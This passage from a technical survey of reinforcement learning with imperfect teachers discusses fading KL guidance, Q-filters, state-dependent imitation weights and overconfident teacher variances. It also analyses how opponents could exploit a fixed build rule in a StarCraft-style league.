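*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested fading guidance with a deliberately imperfect rule. A simulated car on a motorway gets stuck behind two slow vehicles. To escape, it has to slow down further, change lanes behind one of them and then overtake, which lowers its reward at first. A simple rule-based controller can do this but drives too cautiously.

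The agent was a version of SAC with nine possible actions. Its loss included a reverse KL term to a softened version of the controller's rule, which gave the controller's action a probability of 0.9. The term's weight started at 2 and fell along with SAC's entropy coefficient. The agent also trained on 200 recorded episodes of the controller's driving, with a bonus of 2 for each recorded action. These recordings made up 60% of the training data at first and none after 1,000 episodes.

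| Training | Escapes | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 0% | 21.3 | 0% |
| With the KL term | 0% | 26.8 | 0% |
| With the recordings | 100% | 36.7 | 5% |
| With both | 100% | 44.9 | 0% |
| The controller itself | 100% | 24.7 | 0% |

The agent with both kinds of help earned 82% more reward than its teacher, so a poor rule need not limit an agent permanently. But Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent with a constant KL weight, so it is unclear how much the fading contributed. With the KL term alone, the agent never learned to escape, although the controller always escapes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reduced exploration. Their discount factor of 0.8, at two steps per second, may also be a reason. A reward five seconds away counts only 11% as much as an immediate one, so slowing down may look like a mistake once the KL term has faded.

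Decaying the loss weight also needs a schedule, and nobody knows the right one in advance. *SCAPE* (2021), which trained robots on flawed demonstrations, points out that the agent can still copy bad behaviour while the weight is falling.

### Letting the critic decide

A more selective remedy is to apply the loss only where the expert's action seems better than the agent's own. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, call this a *Q-filter*. Their imitation loss for demonstrated actions $a_i$ is

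$$L=\sum_i\big\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the critic rates the demonstrated action higher than the agent's and 0 otherwise, so the loss becomes zero in each state where the agent finds a better action.

"Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations" trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. Its method includes a filter that drops the imitation loss wherever the critic rates the policy's action above the demonstrator's. With three blocks and a reward only for the finished tower, the method succeeded in 99% of attempts. Imitation alone succeeded in 1%. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning also succeeded in 1%, because the untrained critic ruined the copied policy almost immediately. Removing the filter slowed learning with three blocks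 but had mixed effects on taller towers, where each method was run only once or twice.

Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), a smoothly decreasing weight beat the Q-filter in every test. The paper suggests this is because the filter switches the loss on and off abruptly and the critic makes mistakes early in training. According to *SCAPE*, the switching can also make gradients oscillate. Zhang and colleagues tried a filtered loss too, and it did worse than the bonus for recorded actions. Their filter applied the loss only where the network already rated the controller's action at least as high as every other action, so the loss could strengthen an existing preference but not correct a wrong one.

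A loss weight that varies with the advantage avoids the abrupt switch but still depends on the advantage estimates. Bonetta and colleagues considered such a weight for SAGE because copying a wrong suggestion makes the policy more certain, and so less likely to ask for help in similar states. They note that an untrained critic can't filter suggestions reliably, so the weighted loss at first acts much like the unweighted one.

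Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, AOPD, uses no critic. It multiplies each teacher action's term in the forward KL by that action's advantage for the current student, so the loss discourages teacher actions that would lower the student's reward. AOPD estimates this loss from the student's own attempts and their final rewards, weighting each sampled word by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, capped at 4. A student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained this way on mathematics, beat the other methods by 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points on two competition benchmarks, but results on programming were mixed.

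For rules like those in RGPS, however, such a filter could remove the main benefit. If a one-hot rule picks an action to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001, the ratio is 1,000, and the cap cuts it to 4. The push on that action's score is then only about 4 times as strong as that of an ordinary policy gradient, compared with 5,000 times for the rule term in the earlier example.

Even with a perfect advantage estimate, a filter can switch off a good rule too early. The Lair's advantage is negative until the agent follows it up, so the filter would disable the rule before the agent had learned to train Hydralisks. This happens because the advantage reflects what the current agent can do with a Lair, while the expert wrote the rule for a trained agent. It makes more sense to leave the rule unfiltered at first and turn the filter on once the agent has practised the whole chain.

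### Setting the strength state by state

If all rules have the same weight, the policy is held to doubtful rules as strongly as to firm ones. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) vary how strongly the policy is constrained according to how consistently people act. In their system, SiLRI, a person can take over a robot arm during training, and one network learns the average human action in each state and how much the actions vary. The robot has to stay close to the average where people act consistently, and may move further away where they don't.

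A second network sets the weight $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The weight rises when the robot strays beyond the permitted distance and falls towards zero when the robot is within it. The policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2\Big],$$

where $\beta(s)$ is the average human action.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with real robots. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a strong earlier method. The clearest case was hanging a decorative knot on a small hook, which people find hard to do consistently. SiLRI reached 100% success after an hour, while an agent that only imitated people fell to 40% as it collected more of their clumsy corrections.

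Another test, in which a robot learned to close a bin, replaced the variable weight with a constant 0.5. The robot learned just as quickly at first, then got worse as flawed interventions accumulated. This is the most direct evidence here that a permanent weight is harmful, though it comes from a single task. Without any imitation term, the robot reached a similar level about 13 minutes later.

This scheme doesn't transfer directly to RGPS, because a single written rule has no variation to measure. A team could ask several experts and give less weight to rules they disagree on, but this wouldn't catch mistakes the experts share.

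The variable weight is useful even without such a measure. The designer can set a minimum probability for the rule's action and let the program find the weight that maintains it. With a minimum of 5%, the agent tries a good rule's action often enough to learn its value from reward, and the weight then falls to zero. If the action lowers the reward by 0.5, the agent still takes it 5% of the time and loses 0.025 on average. A constant weight of 0.1 would make that loss four times as large.

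### When withdrawing the teacher does the damage

Fading out the guidance relies on the reward to preserve what was good about it. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a case where it did not. They returned to CybORG, the simulated computer network from their earlier experiments, with a better prompt that raised their language-model teacher's average reward by about 35%, to roughly 70.

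One student, a network with only 64,910 parameters, learned from the teacher's advice alone for 240 episodes, then stopped learning, and matched the teacher. A second student had the same loss, but the reward gradually replaced the teacher's influence. It started equally well but then deteriorated, and by about episode 2,000 it was no better than an agent that never had a teacher.

Tholl and colleagues tried seven remedies:

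- Three changed how the critic learned, by giving more weight to states that followed the teacher's actions, adding training passes, or stopping its learning during the transition.
- One started from a critic that had already trained for 10,000 episodes.
- One adjusted the learning rates, and another faded the teacher out by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Both only slowed the decline.
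- The last replaced the single recommended action with a KL divergence to the teacher's full distribution. The student began worse and did better after the transition, but still fell short of the teacher.

None of the seven consistently beat the teacher. An agent trained on reward alone for 50,000 episodes occasionally beat the teacher after episode 23,000, but its average did not stay above the distilled student's. But in one of nine other networks, the reward-trained agent overtook the distilled student after about 700 episodes, so the result depends on the task.

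The decline points to a failure of the learning algorithm, such as noisy updates or a poor trade-off between immediate and later rewards. Tholl and colleagues suspect that the reward favours a different policy from the teacher's. That can't be the whole explanation, because they measured both students by the same reward and the teacher's policy earned more. A perfect learning algorithm would not have replaced the better policy with a worse one.

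For RGPS, this means that a correct rule may still need protection after the agent has learned it. The policy gradient favours the right action on average, but only weakly when the gain is small, and updates from thousands of other states can gradually undo the behaviour. Keeping a small permanent weight on the rule helps prevent this, and the harm it can do per step has a known maximum. Setting a minimum probability for the right action works better still, because the program then raises the weight again only if the agent starts to forget.

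### Teachers that are confident where they know nothing

KL terms can also fail because the teacher is too certain. Rudner and colleagues traced the slow and unstable learning they observed to this cause. In robotics, a copied policy usually predicts a mean action $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$. The variance ought to grow in states unlike the demonstrations, but in an ordinary neural network it shrinks towards zero there. The gradient of a reverse KL contains the term

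$$\frac{a-\mu_0(s)}{\sigma_0^2(s)},$$

so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes the pull a hundred times stronger. The agent feels the strongest pull exactly where the teacher has no data.

One experiment changed only the variance of a teacher whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the gradients exploded and the returns dropped or collapsed. Another experiment, a door-opening task with a simulated hand, compared several ways of estimating the variance around the same mean actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents trained with variances from neural networks reached at most 20% success and then got worse. Those trained with variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, reached almost 100%. Setting a lower limit on the variance did not solve the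 problem, because the teacher still pulled the agent towards poor actions in unfamiliar states.

A hand-written target avoids the exploding gradients. With a forward KL, the loss's gradient with respect to each score is at most 1 in size before it is multiplied by the rule weight, and it is zero outside the critical states.

Applying the divergence loss only to hand-picked critical states does not avoid false confidence. A one-hot rule assigns all probability to one action, and its condition may cover situations the expert never considered. For example, "Build a Spire or Hydralisk Den after observing an enemy air unit" applies just as firmly when the agent sees one stray flyer while Roaches are attacking its base. Narrowing the rule's condition is a better remedy than label smoothing, which, like a lower limit on the variance, softens the target equally everywhere and carries no information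 about where the rule is unreliable.

### Opponents who expect the rule

In a game, an opponent can also exploit a good rule. This is an inference from how the league works, and no published experiment with RGPS tests it. If the main agent reliably builds a Hydralisk Den after seeing an air unit, an exploiter could show it one cheap flyer and then attack on the ground while the agent is short of resources.

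Let the main agent's expected results be:

| | Real air attack | Feint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent responds | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Agent ignores it | −0.4 | 0.1 |

If neither side can tell what the other will do, the agent's best strategy is to respond half the time, which gives an average result of −0.1. An agent that always responds faces only feints and gets −0.3.

The rule weight determines how close the agent comes to that. Up to a weight of 0.2, the equilibrium result stays at −0.1. The opponent feints more often, so the reward pushes harder against the rule until the agent again responds half the time. At a weight of 0.3, the agent responds 75% of the time and its result falls to −0.2. At 0.4 and above, it always responds.

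Han and colleagues' data don't show whether this happened. On the last day of the 57-day run, the main agent won more than half its matches against every agent in the league except a few of the newest exploiters, and the paper does not analyse how those exploiters won. League training can correct an exploitable rule only if some exploiter discovers the feint. Otherwise the rule looks sound throughout training, and the agent falls for the feint when a human player first tries it.
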